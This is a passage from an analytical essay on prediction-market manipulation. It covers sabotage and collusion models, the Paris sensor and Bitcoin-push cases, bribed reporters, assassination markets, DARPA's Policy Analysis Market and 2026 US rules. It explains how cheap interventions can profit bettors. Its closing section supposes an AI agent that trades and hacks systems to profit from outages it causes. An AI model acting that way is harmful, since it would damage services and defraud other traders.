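The traders start with different opinions about the project and also receive private information. Each then chooses an effort m, positive if it helps the project and negative if it harms it. The model measures probability in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. A trader's final log-odds are the sum of their starting opinion, everybody's information and everybody's efforts. The cost of effort starts at zero and rises ever more steeply, and harming the project costs as much as helping it.

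How hard the traders push depends on how far they disagree with the price. At the best level of effort,

cost of a little more effort = (π − p) / A,

where π is the trader's own probability of success, p is the price and A measures how much the trader dislikes risk. A cautious trader makes smaller bets and so has less reason to interfere. Because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, everyone with a net bet does at least a little. A fixed cost, such as a real chance of dismissal, would stop the people with small bets altogether.

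Suppose two traders dislike risk equally and the price settles at 20%. If the optimist puts the chance of success at 50%, the pessimist must put it at about 6% in the model. Their estimates differ from the price by 30 and 14 percentage points, so if the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort, the optimist puts in just over twice as much effort as the pessimist. Nearly two thirds of their combined effort cancels out, which means the company pays for some damage and for the work of repairing it. The remaining effort makes the project more likely to succeed.

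When the two traders are equally cautious, that remainder helps projects priced below 50% and harms those priced above it. This happens because a given push in log-odds changes the probability most when the probability is near 50%, so the trader whose belief is closer to 50% gets more from the same effort. At a price of exactly 50%, the two traders' efforts cancel. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that the net push never raises an unlikely project's chance of success above 50%. The manager still receives an accurate price, because it takes the interference into account, but the interference has somewhat changed the project being forecast.

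I would not rely on the direction of the effect in a real office, because it depends on the assumption that sabotage takes as much effort as help. If sabotage is easier, as it usually is in software, the net effect shifts towards failure. The model also assumes that traders have no other stake in the project, but most employees would like to keep their jobs and see their work succeed, which shifts the effect towards success. Its other assumptions are that each trader treats the price as fixed, that everyone knows everyone else can interfere, and that nobody investigates. The finding most likely to hold outside the model is that the efforts to help and to sabotage don't fully cancel.

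### Traders who also decide the result

Two people who can influence the outcome might do better by cooperating than by fighting, and they can cooperate without talking to each other. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) further develops the model behind the earlier example of Alice and Bob, who trade one after the other and then vote. The model resembles a market that Chakraborty and Das had run with students, who bet on how a class would rate its instructor. It also resembles Augur, a platform where the people who report results can bet on them.

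The market opens at 50%, and Alice and Bob each privately favour yes or no. The contract is worth $1 if both vote yes, 50 cents if they split and nothing if both vote no. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes for what he believes.

Suppose that Alice has raised the price to r, so that her best vote is yes. If Bob trades, he can also vote yes, which makes the contract worth $1, and move the price to 1. Under the logarithmic rule with b set to 1, this earns him −ln r. Or he can vote no, which makes the contract worth 50 cents, and move the price to one half. He then earns

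½ ln(0.5/r) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − r)).

The two choices pay the same when r = 4(1 − r), which gives r = 0.8. Below 0.8, Bob earns more by agreeing with Alice, because he can still profit enough from pushing the price up to 1. Above 0.8, he earns more by voting against her and correcting the price downwards.

The equivalent threshold is 0.75 under the quadratic rule, the market version of the Brier score. Bob earns (1 − r)² by agreeing and (r − 0.5)² by disagreeing, which are equal when r is halfway between 0.5 and 1. Chakraborty and Das give 0.7275 for the spherical rule, which divides the probability a forecaster gave the actual result by a measure of the whole forecast's size. Each rule also has a mirror-image threshold below one half, at 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2725.

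What Alice does depends on how likely Bob is to trade. If he will probably stay out and vote honestly, there is an informative equilibrium, a stable pair of strategies in which an observer can learn something from the price. Suppose the market uses the quadratic rule, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's honest vote is yes, and there is only a 3% chance that he trades. She still votes to suit her trade, but she sets the price at about 86%, which is her true expectation of the average vote. If her opinion and Bob's are related, an observer who knows the set-up can infer from the price what she privately believed.

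If Bob is more likely to trade, the equilibrium becomes collusive. Alice moves the price exactly to the threshold, and Bob moves it the rest of the way and votes with her. Under the logarithmic rule with b = $1,000, she makes $470 and he makes $223. Together they make $693, the most that the market maker can lose. Alice gets 68% of the profit under this rule, 75% under the quadratic rule and 78% under the spherical rule. The organiser has paid the maximum subsidy but learns almost nothing about the instructor, because Alice's price now reflects only which way she thought Bob leaned.

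Even a small chance that Bob will trade can tip the market into collusion. In the quadratic example, Alice switches once that chance passes about 5%. Under the logarithmic rule, she switches at 17% when she has almost no idea how he will vote, and at 4% when she is 82% sure. An organiser who lets people trade on a result they decide, and hopes that most won't bother, may have very little margin for error.

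Honest voters who stay out of the market provide better protection. When Chakraborty and Das add other voters who never trade, Bob no longer knows the result in advance. His threshold then depends on his own opinion, so his choices reveal something about what he believes. Traders without a vote help less. If they trade before Alice, they only change her starting price, and if they trade after Bob, they don't affect either of them.

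The model leaves out several things that would matter in practice. Alice and Bob each trade once, in a fixed order, and care only about their average profit. Chance determines whether Bob trades, whereas a real Bob could see the available profit and decide to join. The model also assigns no cost to lying. Suppose instead that a Bob who believes no would suffer harm to his conscience or reputation equivalent to losing $100 if he voted yes. With b = $1,000, Alice can still make voting yes worth his while by stopping at 76.6% instead of 80%, which leaves him more of the profit. Her own gain falls from $470 to $427. To rule out the bargain at every price above 50%, the cost to Bob would have to reach $693, the market maker's maximum loss.

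## Cases in which bettors changed the event or its measurement

If the break-even calculation is right, manipulation should occur where someone can hold many contracts and change the result cheaply. The known cases mostly fit this prediction, but only one of the main cases below ended in a guilty plea. Support for the others ranges from strong statistical evidence to one person's own account.

### The temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport

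In April 2026, Polymarket settled its daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris using one automated weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, which belongs to the French weather service, Météo-France. On 15 April, the temperature at the station reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. Then, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged. A similar jump of 4°C had appeared on the evening of 6 April. Each spike became the highest temperature recorded that day.

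NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader staked $119 on the temperature on 15 April passing about 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. Insurance Journal describes it as a bet that 18°C would not be the day's maximum, while a historian's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, describes it as a bet on 22°C. Whatever the exact terms, $119 bought contracts that paid out about $21,500, so the trader paid roughly half a cent for each $1 contract, and other traders considered the result almost impossible.

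If the trader did tamper with the sensor, making a win nearly certain would have added about $21,400 to the expected payout of the 21,500 contracts. Warming a thermometer costs almost nothing, so the only serious deterrent would have been the risk of getting caught.

Traders and independent meteorologists spotted the strange readings and discussed them on a French weather forum. Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies insurance policies that pay out on weather data from the airport, reported them to Météo-France. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike, and that the winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, NPR reported.

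Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. In a statement to DL News, it cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", which are fairly strong evidence that somebody interfered with the equipment but don't show who did it. The hair dryer that made the story famous is an unverified rumour, according to Euronews (2026), and forum users also suggested a lighter. Press reports from April describe an open investigation and name no suspect.

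It is also unclear how many people won. DL News found that a handful of new accounts had done well on the two days, but these could belong to several people or to one. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that one unknown user won around $34,000 across both spikes, while Euronews reports almost €30,000 from 6 April alone. The two amounts are about equal, so Euronews may have attributed both days' winnings to 6 April.

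On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to a station at Le Bourget airport. Engadget saw no indication that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings. Le Bourget is also a single station, so the same trick would work there unless it is better guarded. In July, France ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website, but the French gambling regulator, ANJ, gave the promotion of illegal gambling as the reason in its announcement, *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). ANJ had been looking into the company since November 2024.

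A false reading could harm people on aircraft as well as traders on the losing side. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's readings for take-offs and landings and to choose runways, and Hallali warned that a mistake in them can be dangerous. The two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, more than double the usual volume, but their prices did not reflect the risk to aircraft.

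The Philadelphia Inquirer recounts an 1871 report that speculators who bet on rain sometimes stopped up the pipes that fed the gauge. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures printed in newspapers. Others altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspaper offices, so the Weather Bureau asked editors to refuse any report with erasures. There was also talk in New Orleans of newspapers dropping the figures for a month to curb the gambling. In 1929, after rumours that the city's weather official had stopped issuing hourly reports, the head of the Bureau said it could hardly withhold such important information from the public.

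### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

The evidence in the Paris case comes from two evenings, whereas Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract settled 288 times a day, which allowed Dai and colleagues to compare thousands of settlements. Their data covered the contract's first eight weeks, from 12 February to 8 April 2026, and included more than 60 million Polymarket trades by 243,155 wallets in 16,073 five-minute windows. They matched these with every Bitcoin trade on Binance, starting from July 2025 to include trading before the contract existed.

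The wallets on Polymarket are public, but the Binance data include only the price, size and direction of each trade. So the researchers could only infer that the same person bought the contract and then pushed the price of Bitcoin.

They began by measuring how unusual the last ten seconds of each window were:

push intensity = |net buying in the last 10 seconds| / typical |net buying| in 10 seconds earlier in the window.

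The typical figure is the median over the first 250 seconds. Half of all windows scored below about 0.9. The researchers labelled the top tenth of windows as manipulated. These 1,613 windows each scored at least 16.11. The score uses neither the contract's price nor its result, so the researchers could check fairly whether the late pushes had changed who won.

The table shows how often the underdog won, meaning the side that traders thought less likely ten seconds before the close.

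| Price of the favourite 10 seconds before the close | Underdog's wins in normal windows | Underdog's wins when a large push favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90 cents or more | 1.0% | 34.2% |

Someone who bought the underdog at 10 cents and could count on a large push in its favour would collect 34 cents on average.

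A large purchase moves the price whatever the buyer's motive, so the table alone doesn't prove manipulation. Good news about Bitcoin might have arrived late, but part of the move reversed too quickly to fit that explanation. The purchases might also have been hedges, since a market maker who has sold contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises might buy some Bitcoin as protection. Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, when one side is already priced above 90 cents, a small move in Bitcoin barely changes the contract's value, so there is almost nothing to hedge, yet pushes reversed the expected outcome in a third of those windows. Second, market makers built up their exposure steadily over the five minutes, whereas the Bitcoin trades came in a burst at the end.

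To estimate the profits, the researchers picked out wallets that had traded in at least five of the manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. These 821 wallets, about one in 300, together made $8.2 million in those windows and roughly broke even in the rest. In the manipulated windows, market makers lost $0.6 million and everyone else lost $7.6 million. These figures exclude trading fees.

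I trust the dollar figures less than the table. The researchers chose these wallets for their winnings, and traders who were merely lucky would also tend to do no better than average in other windows. The selection rule probably picked up some lucky traders and some who noticed the pushes and followed them. It would also have missed any manipulator who spread the profits over many small wallets.

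A push probably cost little compared with the profit. In the manipulated windows, typical net buying or selling on Binance was about $18,000 in ten seconds, so a push at the threshold came to around $290,000. The trader could resell the Bitcoin afterwards, and if buying and reselling lost 0.2% including fees, the push would cost about $580. The 821 wallets together made an average of $5,096 per manipulated window.

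The fifteen-minute version of the contract settled on the same kind of price and had been Polymarket's most heavily traded Bitcoin contract before the five-minute one arrived. Yet it raised late trading on Binance by only about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and no reversal followed. The study's model suggests that this is because a push can change the result only if ordinary trading has left the price close to the line, which becomes less likely as trading goes on. In the model, a push can decide the result half of the time after one round of trading, but only about 15% of the time after ten rounds if informed traders place 30% of the orders.

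The researchers posted their first version on 30 June 2026, Bloomberg reported it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced on 30 July that it would settle on an average price. Large pushes against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more succeeded 27% of the time before the change and 2.5% afterwards, about the same as the 2.0% in normal windows. Of the 921 wallets that the same rule picked out in the weeks before the change, 323 kept trading afterwards, in an average of about 1,850 windows each, so departures alone don't explain why the wallets' profits from late pushes vanished.

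### People who control the event

A chief executive can determine the outcome of bets on what they will say. In October 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about $84,000 on which words people would say during the quarterly earnings call of Coinbase, a crypto exchange. At the end of the call, chief executive Brian Armstrong said he had been following the market and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Everyone who had bet that those words would be said won. Armstrong later wrote that he had done this spontaneously and that a colleague had posted a link to the market during the call.

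There is no evidence that Armstrong had bet, and he didn't try to hide what he was doing. But saying the words took him almost no effort and made the result certain. An executive who had bought contracts through a friend could have worked the same words into an answer about strategy without anyone noticing. George Santos had similar control over the contract on his own attendance at the State of the Union address, and the CFTC penalised him. The phrase "corruption-prone event contracts", from the title of Macey and Enriques's paper, fits contracts like these two.

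For comparison, a proven case comes from basketball. Jontay Porter, a reserve for the Toronto Raptors, left a game in January 2024 after about four minutes, complaining of an eye injury, and another in March after about three, saying he felt ill. Gamblers who knew his plans had bet that his points and other statistics would fall below the bookmakers' estimates. According to the NBA, one of them staked $80,000 on the March game to win $1.1 million, but the bookmaker found the betting suspicious and did not pay. The league banned Porter for life that April. In July he pleaded guilty in federal court to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and admitted that he had agreed to leave games early so that the gamblers would win. He said he was trying to clear large gambling debts.

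Porter could guarantee that he would score no points, as any player can, but not that he would score 30. The bets were on his statistics alone, so he didn't need his teammates' help, and his team didn't have to lose. The bookmaker knew who its customer was and could withhold the money. The Paris traders lacked this protection because the account's owner was anonymous and the contract had already paid.

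### Pressure on whoever reports the result

When a contract settles on a news report, bettors can try to change the payout by pressuring the reporter. According to Insurance Journal, an Israeli journalist has claimed that Polymarket users pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. This is his own account, not the finding of a court or an investigation. If it is accurate, the users could not change where a missile had landed, but they tried to change the report, which might have been worth just as much to them. The St. Louis gamblers who offered bribes to weather officials were also trying to change the measurement of an event.

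The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine. The institute confirmed that somebody made an unauthorised change to the map on the night of 15 November 2025. The news site 404 Media reported that the map briefly showed a Russian advance into the city of Myrnohrad, and that this coincided with the settlement of a Polymarket contract on the city's capture. The institute removed the change and apologised to its readers. Its statement did not say who had made the change or mention betting, so a betting motive is only suspected, though the timing makes the suspicion reasonable.

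Bettors could also manipulate music charts by using software to fake listeners. The clearest evidence that this is feasible comes from a criminal case about royalties, which involved no betting. In a 2024 indictment, US prosecutors accused a musician named Michael Smith of using automated accounts to play songs billions of times and collect more than $10 million. They quoted his 2017 estimate that 1,040 accounts, each playing 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 streams a day. He allegedly spread the plays over thousands of songs so that none would stand out. Someone betting on a chart would have to concentrate the plays on one song, which a streaming service could spot more easily, but would need to continue only until the contract settled.

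### What the vulnerable contracts have in common

Each of these results depended on a single input that somebody could easily change, such as a thermometer or one player's time on court. Using several sources helps only if changing one doesn't change the others. The Bitcoin contract already used a price that a service called Chainlink combined from many exchanges. But traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges keep those prices within a few hundredths of a per cent of each other, so moving the price on Binance can move the others too. Thermometers in different places aren't linked in this way. People noticed the heating of the one at Charles de Gaulle because readings elsewhere didn't rise with it.

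The outcome was also either close, so it took less effort to change, or thought very unlikely, so the trader could buy many more contracts for the same money. At about half a cent each, $119 bought about 21,500 contracts. At 50 cents each, it would have bought 238, and making a win certain would have added only $119 to the expected payout.

An outcome can look nearly settled to traders and still be easy to reverse. Bitcoin's median move over a full five-minute window was 0.066%. If its moves shrink with the square root of time, as they do in standard models of prices, a side that is ahead by only 0.03% with ten seconds left should win about 95% of the time, assuming nobody manipulates the price. But a modest push to the price could erase that lead. A designer who checks only for contracts priced near 50 cents would miss many of the windows that manipulators overturned.

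Finally, a brief act was enough because settlement depended on a single moment. This is true of a daily maximum as well as a price taken at the end of a window, because one false peak can set the maximum and correct readings later in the day cannot lower it. Similarly, a contract on whether someone says a word is settled once they say it. If the Paris contracts had settled on the day's average temperature, 12 minutes of heating would have barely changed the result.

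### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Most of these cases came to light because the people involved were careless or didn't try to hide what they did. The Paris trader bet far more than usual on a reading that every nearby station contradicted, one of Porter's associates bet $80,000 on a reserve player, and Armstrong announced what he was doing. A person who heated a sensor by one degree on a warm afternoon and won $500 would probably have escaped notice. So the known cases can't show how often careful manipulators succeed or how much they make.

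The known cases also leave out the contracts that nobody touched. Polymarket ran a Paris temperature contract every day in April, and Insurance Journal reports suspicious readings on two of those days. Across all exchanges and subjects, untouched contracts must vastly outnumber the known cases. The Bitcoin study finds evidence of manipulation in what happened during the windows it examined, but it doesn't supply a rate either. It labels 10% of windows as manipulated because the researchers chose to examine the top tenth, and they would have labelled 10% even if every trader had been honest.

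Some suspicious cases may be innocent. Instruments fail, and in a market with hundreds of thousands of traders, a few will hold a long-shot bet on the day of a strange reading. Météo-France's inspection of the station is therefore better evidence about tampering than the size of anyone's winnings.

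## Assassination markets and contracts that work as bounties

A worry older than the cases above is that a market could pay somebody to kill. In an assassination market, people bet on the date of a named person's death, and whoever causes the death can collect by "predicting" the date. A contract on a server failure or a coup can unintentionally reward whoever causes the event in the same way, so the idea matters even to designers who would never list a contract on a death.

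### Where the idea came from

Timothy May's *Cyphernomicon* (1994) is a long set of notes for the cypherpunks, a group who hoped that encryption would free people from government control. It lists contract killing among the "abhorrent markets" that anonymous digital money would make possible, and warns that nearly anyone controversial could attract enough "contributions". May's answers were mostly advice to potential victims, such as keeping their online names separate from their real identities. He also offered the consolation that fewer people would die in wars and state terrorism, but gave no evidence that these markets would reduce war. He had already debated the subject on another mailing list with David Friedman, a libertarian author, and with Hanson.

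Jim Bell's *Assassination Politics* (1997), an essay that first circulated in 1995 and 1996, added a way to raise the money. Members of the public would send anonymous donations, each naming a government employee. An organisation would publish the total for each name and pay it to whoever had correctly predicted the date of that person's death, without asking whether the winner was involved in the death. Bell calculated that the prize would be $250,000 if one American in a thousand gave $1.

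Bell claimed that the scheme would be legal because the donors would only be rewarding a correct prediction and would pay even if the death were natural. This argument is weak, since Bell calls the money a bounty in the essay and a court would probably ask what the donors meant to pay for. But Bell was right that a payment for accuracy can disguise a payment for causing the event. The website market in an earlier section paid the same $3,198 to the analyst who discovered an attack and to the engineer who caused one.

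May complained in 1997 that Bell was "a relative latecomer", because cypherpunks had known about anonymous contract killing for years. The engineer Wei Dai replied in *Re: Untraceable Contract Killings* (1997) that Bell's scheme added a way for many people to pay for a killing without communicating with each other. It would not help someone who wanted a neighbour dead, but it could make a big difference when the target had many enemies.

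### What turns a forecast contract into a bounty

A bounty differs from an ordinary forecast contract mainly because some of its funders are willing to lose money. Leaving fees aside, one trader's profit is another's loss, so anyone who profits by causing an event takes the money from people who bet against it. Ordinary traders stop betting against an event once they suspect that somebody controls it, but these funders continue because they want the event to happen and treat the lost bet as payment for it.

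In the earlier market on whether a company's website will go down on Friday, a $1 contract on an outage costs 2 cents. Suppose 500 angry customers each bet $100 that the site will stay up. A saboteur can take the other side of all these bets by buying about 51,000 outage contracts for about $1,020. If the site goes down, the saboteur makes a profit of $50,000 and each customer loses $100. If it stays up, each customer makes about $2. Each customer has therefore offered a $100 bounty for taking the site down.

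The trading record would not show why the customers placed these bets. A rival shop that expects extra sales during an outage might make the same trades, betting against an outage to even out its income.

For a contract to work as a bounty, one person or a small group must also be able to cause the event. A contract on next year's national rainfall would not work as a bounty, however much customers bet on it, because nobody could bring about the outcome to collect the money.

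The prize must also exceed the cost and risk of acting, which is the break-even condition again. If the saboteur could raise the chance of an outage from 2% to 90%, the contracts would bring an expected profit of about $44,900, and sabotage would be profitable if it cost less than that, including the risk of prison. The low starting price means the saboteur needs only $1,020 in advance, compared with $50,000 at 50 cents per contract. It doesn't make the prize larger, because the most the saboteur can win is the $50,000 that the customers put up.

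Bell's use of an exact date has the same effect. Bell estimated that a 50-year-old has about 10,000 days left to live, so a random guess at the date has roughly one chance in 10,000 of being right. To discourage such guesses, Bell suggested charging about a thousandth of the prize for each one, ten times what a random guess is worth. In a prediction market, traders would sell a contract this overpriced until its price fell. Bell's scheme gives them no way to do that, so only somebody with special knowledge of the death, or control over it, has a good reason to enter.

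A sponsor can accidentally fund a bounty on an event it doesn't want. A company that subsidises a market scoring rule expects to lose money in return for information. In the website market with stakes of $1,000, a trader who makes an outage certain earns $3,912, all of which can come from the company's subsidy.

Life insurance has raised the same problem for much longer. People have committed murder to collect on policies they bought for that purpose, as Hanson notes in "Foul Play in Information Markets", a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). The insurer doesn't want the death, but the policy offers a large payment to someone who can cause it. Rules that require the buyer to have an "insurable interest", such as a family tie or a debt that makes the death a real loss, keep strangers from buying these policies.

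### Attention, competition and a shortage of funders

One objection is that a large win would attract the police, who could start investigating a suspicious death with the list of people who had bet on it. The Maduro and Paris bets both attracted attention, but press reports from April named no suspect in the Paris case. Attention is therefore a much stronger deterrent where the exchange knows its customers. US-regulated exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). Bell wanted a system in which even the organiser could not identify the winner. The killer would still have to escape an ordinary murder investigation, in which police can use witnesses and physical evidence without tracing the money.

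Other people can also bet before the actor does, which raises the price and leaves the actor less to win, as in the website market. Cypherpunks objected in the 1990s that the intended victim could bet too, which would reduce the killer's winnings, and that a rush of bets on one date would be a warning.

Bell's answer was to keep every prediction secret until after the death. That would deal with the objection, but the market would then give no forecast for anyone to read. A public price at least gives the target some warning. People usually run prediction markets to get forecasts, so hiding the bets until the event has happened is a fairly reliable sign that the market has some other purpose.

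The strongest practical objection is that hardly anyone would pay. Wei Dai argued that when a target has many enemies, all of them benefit from the death whether or not they contributed, so each would rather let the others pay. He thought it "almost certain" that the scheme would fail for this reason. In the website example, each customer's $100 is 0.2% of the prize and barely changes the chance of an outage, so a customer who cared only about the result would keep the money. A single rich enemy would not have this problem, but would also have no need to pool money with strangers.

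The record mostly supports Wei Dai. In 2013, a self-described crypto-anarchist opened an assassination market that took deposits in bitcoin and listed Barack Obama, then US president, among its targets. The three best-known people on its list were all still alive in November 2026. By 2015 observers suspected that the site was defunct, and in 2018 somebody cashed out the deposits. Some people did contribute, so not everyone was free-riding. But the donors could not make the site's anonymous operator keep the promise to pay, and a potential killer had no good reason to trust it.

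These objections don't rule out a bounty on a less extreme act. Far more people would be willing to take down a website than to kill someone, and investigators would put less effort into finding them. A company that subsidises its own market would also be supplying the money for the bounty.

### The Policy Analysis Market

The best-known political fight over this idea concerned a market that never opened. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began developing the Policy Analysis Market in May 2001 from an idea by Net Exchange, a San Diego firm. Traders were to bet on political developments in several Middle Eastern countries, the welfare of the United States, and some other current concerns. They would also have been able to bet on combinations of events. Hanson, who worked on the project, gives the example of forecasting how the chance of unrest in Saudi Arabia would depend on whether American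 troops left.

On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan condemned the project as a betting parlour for terrorism. They warned that terrorists could profit from an attack they were planning, or could "make false bets to mislead intelligence authorities". The project's website gave their criticism some support, because a small part of its sample screens showed contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of Jordan's king. The Pentagon announced the project's cancellation within a day.

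People still disagree about what the market would have let traders bet on. Hahn and Tetlock's introduction says where and when terrorists would strike, while Hanson's chapter in the same book says that it would have focused on broad political trends. Sukumaran, in *Cryptology, Digital Assassination and the Terrorism Futures Markets*, saw some resemblance to Bell's scheme. If Hanson's description is right, the resemblance is slight, because one person can't easily cause unrest across Saudi Arabia and nobody was collecting money from people who hoped for it. A contract on Arafat's assassination would have been closer to Bell's scheme, because one person could have killed him.

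Hanson saw a benefit even if terrorists did trade. Brown Political Review's *Profiting from Terrorism* quotes him as saying that they would be "giving up information to gain money", much as an informant does for a bribe. This assumes that the plot already exists, so that the terrorist's purchases raise the contract price and warn the authorities for the cost of the bet. If the bet is the reason for the plot, the government would be paying for an attack that nobody would otherwise have planned. In *Terrorism Futures*, the blogger Peter (2005) reported that Hanson later defended markets on specific features of terrorist attacks, the kind of market that critics had accused the Pentagon of planning. Peter thought these markets might have some value, but much less than markets on how a change in the security budget would affect the harm from terrorism.

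In "Foul Play in Information Markets", Hanson looked for people who had profited from a financial market by committing sabotage, and found none. A thorough investigation found nothing suspicious in bets against airline shares before the attacks of 11 September 2001, though some people had suspected that the traders knew of the attacks in advance. Nobody linked any trades to the 1982 poisonings of the painkiller Tylenol. Hanson argues that the need for secrecy makes it hard for people with money to team up with people who have the skills for sabotage. Share prices move for many other reasons, so an investor would need to back many acts of sabotage to be reasonably sure of a profit, and would risk exposure each time they approached a saboteur.

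That explanation is reassuring about shares, but less so about bounties, which advertise the money openly so that the funders and the saboteur never have to meet. The share-price difficulty also disappears when the contract is about the sabotaged event itself. Hanson recognises that small events are easier to sabotage, and the chapter suggests basing contracts on broad totals instead, restricting who may trade, letting investigators see the trades, or limiting what each person can gain.

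The economist Joseph Stiglitz made a different objection in a 2003 newspaper article that Hanson quotes. He argued that trading could be manipulated, especially with few participants, and could give "a false sense of security" or of alarm. He thought the proposal so badly founded in economics that it almost seemed "a mockery of itself". His worry about a small market is well founded, because the attackers know most about a planned attack and other traders have little reason to bet against them. If the attackers stay out of the market, or bet the wrong way, a low price could lead officials to relax when they shouldn't.

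Hanson replies that a manipulator loses money on average, which attracts better-informed traders who correct the price. The chapter mentions many failed attempts to manipulate speculative markets through trading and only one that apparently succeeded. Newer evidence is more favorable to Stiglitz, since the price changes that Rasooly and Rozzi made on Manifold faded slowly, especially in markets with few traders. Hanson also concedes that if terrorists could time their largest attacks for when the price was most wrong, manipulation might make the market more accurate on average and yet cause it to miss the attacks that mattered most.

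Hahn and Tetlock supported the wider research but thought a terrorism market might have been unworkable, partly because terrorists could learn about the government's security plans from its prices. Hanson's general test is whether a market does worse than the experts, committees and polls it would replace. This test is sensible for false prices, since experts can lie too, but it is less helpful for bounties, because a committee of experts does not offer members of the public thousands of dollars if an attack takes place.

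### Contracts on war, removal and death in 2026

Commercial exchanges now list contracts similar to those on DARPA's sample screens. Grigera Naón's *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (2026) describes Polymarket contracts on whether Russian forces would capture Myrnohrad and whether NASA's Artemis II mission would explode. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, called contracts on conflicts a "complicated question" but defended them as a source of useful information.

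War contracts usually make poor bounties. The winnings from the Maduro bets, for instance, were far too small to pay for a military operation. The greater danger is that officials who already know about an operation, or can influence its date, will bet on it. The advocacy group Public Citizen opposed contracts on geopolitical events partly because of abuse by officials with inside information (*CFTC comment on rulemaking*, 2026). A contract on whether a strike will happen by Friday is more dangerous than one on whether a war will happen this year, because an official who could never start a war alone may still manage to delay a strike until Saturday.

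Contracts on whether a leader will leave office are closer to assassination markets. Kalshi listed one on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose rules did not count death as leaving office. After Khamenei was killed, the exchange declined to pay the traders who had bet on his departure, which led to a dispute. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote that the exchange doesn't "list markets directly tied to death".

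Such an exclusion stops people who bet on departure from profiting on the contract by arranging a killing. But the exchange still has to decide what the contracts are worth after a death, and some settlement rules reward people who bet against departure for a killing. Suppose a leader seems about to resign and a contract on departure costs 90 cents. A trader can bet against it for 10 cents. If a death counts as not leaving office, killing the leader before the resignation turns that 10 cents into $1. Refunding everyone's stake is safer, though traders whose bets had gone badly would get their money back. Settling at the last price before the death largely avoids both problems, as long as nobody can manipulate that price just before the death.

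Even a contract that perfectly excludes death still rewards removing a leader in other ways, including kidnapping and a coup. Excluding death also makes the forecast less useful. An elderly ruler who is unlikely to resign may be most likely to leave office by dying, so a contract that excludes death is a poor guide to how long the ruler will stay in power.

### The law in December 2026

US law lets the CFTC block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law, but does not require it to. Under the statute, the agency "may determine" that such a contract is contrary to the public interest (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*). The agency's 2011 rule was stricter, stating that an exchange "shall not list" these contracts (Milbank, *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive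 Framework for Prediction Markets*, 2026). But the rule did not define the categories, and according to the law firm Cahill, nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute.

A lot depends on what "involve" means. A contract on whether a president will still be in office in June doesn't mention assassination, yet an assassination could settle it. The CFTC's June 2026 proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, tried to define the word. According to Lofchie's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*, the proposed test was whether settlement depends on an occurrence within the listed activity. That test would clearly cover a contract on an assassination. It is less clear whether it would cover the contract on the president, which would usually settle without violence.

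The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026, as Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported. The rule covers the same five activities and sets up a 90-day review, after which the agency can block a contract it finds contrary to the public interest, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

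Congress may go further. On 19 November 2026, the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act by voice vote. The bill would stop exchanges overseen by the CFTC from offering contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. It would also ban contracts whose outcome is reasonably expected to depend mainly on someone's death, even if the wording never mentions death. This second ban would probably cover many contracts on elderly rulers. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed House approval and the president's signature, and it will lapse if the House doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

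Neither measure would do much about a scheme like Bell's, which would never apply for a licence. The June proposal left open how the CFTC's rules should apply even to ordinary prediction markets that run on a blockchain, which KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) lists as a subject for possible later rules. A ban that applies to regulated exchanges could push some of this trading to sites that don't check identities, although those sites have so far had trouble attracting money for killings.

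### What capable AI participants would change

Hanson's chapter is about human saboteurs, so applying its argument to AI is an inference. The chapter describes sabotage as hard to arrange because people with money and people with skill have trouble finding each other secretly. An AI agent with a trading account and the ability to break into computers would have both the money and the skill, so it would not have to approach an accomplice. It could also try many small acts of sabotage, which would make a profit more reliable. This applies mainly to events that software can cause, such as outages and leaks. A physical attack would still require people, and anyone the agent approached could go to the police.

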